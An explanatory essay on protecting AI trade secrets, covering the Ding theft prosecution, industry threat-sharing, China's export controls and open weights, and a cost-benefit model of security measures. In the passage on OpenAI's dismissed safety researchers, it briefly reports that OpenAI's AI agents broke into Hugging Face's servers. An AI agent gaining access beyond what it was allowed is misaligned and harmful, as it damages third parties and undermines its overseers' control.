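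Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. His lawyer argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14 counts, and the FBI announced the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

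On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but upheld his conviction for stealing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and had written that he wanted to help China reach an international level in computing power. But the judge saw no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the government the secrets. Chhabria said the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

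On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He could have received up to ten years on each count. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, on the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus, and on three entities connected with it. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds.

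Lyons told the senators in April, before the acquittal, that "the technology is gone" and predicted cheap Chinese products based on it. He was right that Ding had used Google's technology to attract investors. The judge's later findings give less support to his view that the theft was the work of a state system.

The case also moved slowly compared with progress in AI. Ding was arrested nearly two years after the first uploads and sentenced more than four years after them. Chip and supercomputer designs can stay useful that long, but a new training method might have been out of date before the arrest. Prosecution therefore protects short-lived secrets mainly by discouraging other thieves. Lyons estimates that the Justice Department brings ten to twenty economic espionage cases a year, against thousands of incidents. If there were 2,000 incidents and 20 prosecutions, a thief would have a 1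 per cent chance of facing trial. With a sentence like Ding's, the expected punishment would be less than four days in prison for each theft.

### Government help and proposals for more

Companies often do not disclose thefts. Lyons gives several reasons, including fear of losing access to the Chinese market and of alarming investors. American accounting rules also require companies to report such losses only when they are probable and can be estimated, and few companies can estimate what a stolen design will be worth to a competitor. Lyons proposes giving companies that report state-sponsored theft a share of the resulting fines, paying rewards to individual informants, and banning imports of products made with stolen technology.

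Going to court can expose more secrets. When the Chinese chipmaker YMTC sued its American competitor Micron over patents, a federal court ordered Micron to hand over 73 printed pages of source code. Courts usually limit who may read such evidence, so Lyons's description of this as enforcing theft is too strong. Still, a company deciding whether to sue over a stolen training method has reason to worry about how much more it will have to reveal.

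Companies can warn one another much faster than a court can act. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a system for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to share information about threats, according to the testimony in its *The AI Security Landscape*. Sharing is especially useful against distillation, because a copier can spread its requests over several providers so that none sees the whole campaign. The six members include the three largest American cloud companies but not xAI, although the September advisory named xAI's Grok among the copied models.

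Several proposals would give the government a larger role. Feith recommends lasting channels through which agencies would share classified warnings with AI laboratories, help vet their staff and coordinate the response to break-ins. In return, the laboratories would have to meet serious security standards. He also wants the intelligence agencies to identify start-ups whose technology has become important enough for foreign spies to target. These companies would receive a designated contact and voluntary security checks, and would face stricter duties only if they took on classified work. The Cipher Brief proposes treating AI and advanced computing as critical infrastructure, like electricity, with one federal agency responsible for helping protect them.

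Warnings and voluntary checks are inexpensive and would reach small companies that cannot afford their own counterintelligence staff. Government vetting is a bigger step. Agencies can search records that are closed to employers, but a researcher they reject may never learn why.

### China's controls and its open weights

China also tries to keep valuable knowledge at home. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information about China's progress. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Beijing did not publish these restrictions as formal rules, so it is hard to tell how many people they affected or how strictly officials enforced them.

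Other controls are public. In 2020 China began requiring companies to get permission to export several AI technologies, including algorithms that recommend content to individual users. This gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. The export limits and trade secret rules that two Chinese ministries proposed in October 2026 would extend this approach.

Many Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, while American companies spend heavily to protect theirs. The two policies can be reconciled because published weights do not reveal the training data, the failed experiments or most of the engineering experience behind a model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued in a 2024 interview with a Chinese technology publication that keeping a model closed protects a company only temporarily, and that its lasting advantage is the knowledge its team builds up. On that view, a government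 that wants to protect this advantage should be more concerned about researchers' travel than about the security of their files.

A follower also gives up less by publishing its model than a leader would, because the leader has little use for the follower's weaker model. Publishing also brings the Chinese developer users it could not otherwise serve. A company short of chips can let customers run the model on their own machines, and a foreign bank that would never send its data to a Chinese server may accept a model it can run in its own building. Outside programmers find faults and build tools for the model, and well-known open models help attract staff.

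A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up much of the income from selling access, because other companies can host the same model. It also cannot take the weights back if someone finds a dangerous use for them, and foreign governments can test them freely. These drawbacks would grow if a Chinese company took the lead. Alibaba already keeps the weights of some of its strongest models private, and Moonshot AI waits several days after launch before publishing its weights, so it is briefly the only seller.

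### What secrecy costs staff and outsiders

Strict security makes a laboratory less attractive to researchers, who build their reputations by publishing and talking to colleagues elsewhere. Many of them can choose between several rich employers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* urges companies to survey their staff before tightening security, and to offer flexible working and counselling to security teams. If stricter rules drove away the few dozen people who best understand a new method, those people could spread the secret faster than a spy would.

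Suspicion also falls disproportionately on researchers from China. The think tank MacroPolo found that about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree there. Lyons argues that Chinese law obliges citizens to cooperate with their government's intelligence services, which gives employers a reason to be careful. But almost none of these researchers will steal anything, and treating them all as risks could send some to competitors or back to China. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese espionage, after critics complained that it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin. Feith recommends looking at conduct, privileged access and undisclosed affiliations while protecting civil liberties. Those criteria would have pointed to Ding without Google having to suspect his Chinese-born colleagues.

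Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a company's models are safe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave nine leading AI companies marks from B+ to D− for sharing information. A company can describe its safety practices without revealing how it trains its models, so good security doesn't fully explain a bad mark. Security and openness conflict when outside evaluators need to see confidential systems, and employees have to decide how much to tell them.

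A dispute of this type became public in October 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It described a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not specify what the three had done.

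The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in after its AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissals would discourage other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

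Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint, since outside evaluators can leak secrets too. But if employees do not know where the limit lies, they are safest telling evaluators as little as possible. A company could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which systems an evaluator may examine and which employees may answer questions freely. Less reliable outside evaluation could also make it harder for rivals to trust each other's promises to slow down.

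### When a delay is worth its price

Suppose that a security measure delays a rival by two months but slows its owner by one. The owner seems to gain a month, but that is true only if the rival would otherwise have stolen the secret and the owner loses nothing else by moving more slowly. The measure's value is:

Net value = v × (p × d − 1) − k

Here v is the value of a month's lead over the rival, p is the chance that a theft would succeed without the measure, and d is the number of months the measure would delay the rival in that case. The other costs of losing a month, k, include delayed sales and falling behind domestic competitors. The table uses the earlier figure of $50 million for v.

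| Situation | p | d | k, $ million | Net value, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain theft, no other costs | 1 | 2 | 0 | 50 |
| Theft as likely as not | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival would soon find the method itself | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Likely theft, some lost sales | 0.8 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Certain theft, strong competitors at home | 1 | 2 | 60 | −10 |

If the measure has no other drawbacks, it is worthwhile only when the chance of theft is above one half. In the third case, the rival's own version would be ready a month after the stolen one, so slowing the theft can delay the rival by only one month. Even a theft that is certain to happen is not worth preventing if k is greater than v. The calculation holds only if the owner loses the month once. If the measure slows research by a month every year but delays the rival by two months in total, the advantage is gone after two years.

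The last row describes a common problem for American laboratories, whose closest competitors are often other American laboratories. A company that tightens security alone falls a month behind all of them. If they all adopted the same measure, none would fall behind the others. If k then dropped from $60 million to $20 million, the measure would be worth $30 million to the company instead of costing it $10 million. A common standard could therefore be worthwhile even if no company would adopt it alone, as long as each could check that the others complied.

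The next table applies this reasoning to a secret that will last only a few months. The answers are judgements, since nobody has measured how much most of these protections slow a laboratory or a thief.

| Measure | What it mainly guards | Worth it for a secret that lasts months? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data, two-person approval | Weights | Yes; they cause little delay |
| Small groups for the newest methods | Algorithmic insights, knowledge of failures | Usually, if the groups open up after a fixed period |
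| Monitoring for unusual copying | Documents, code, weights | Yes |
| Lengthy background checks | Everything an employee can reach | Only for posts with lasting access to important secrets |
| Hiding reasoning traces | Outputs | Usually, if trusted evaluators can still see them |
| Restricting customers | Outputs, abilities of new models | Yes for the most dangerous models; lost sales are too high for most others |
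| Altering answers | Outputs | Only with very few false alarms |
| Delaying publication | Algorithmic insights | Yes, until a rival would soon have the method anyway |
| Delaying release | Outputs, abilities of new models | Only if the model is dangerous or greatly speeds up research |
| Isolated, shielded buildings | Weights and insights | Not for a single secret |
| Prosecution | Chip designs and other lasting secrets | Only as a deterrent |

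Isolated buildings are the hardest case. A laboratory that spends two years on one will protect none of its present methods, because rivals will have found or replaced them by the time the building opens. But the building would protect every secret the laboratory produced there afterwards, possibly including a model that could do most of its research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise companies that may eventually need the highest levels of protection to plan now for the slowest parts, such as buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks. Planning costs much less than construction and lets a company decide later whether its secrets are worth the disruption.
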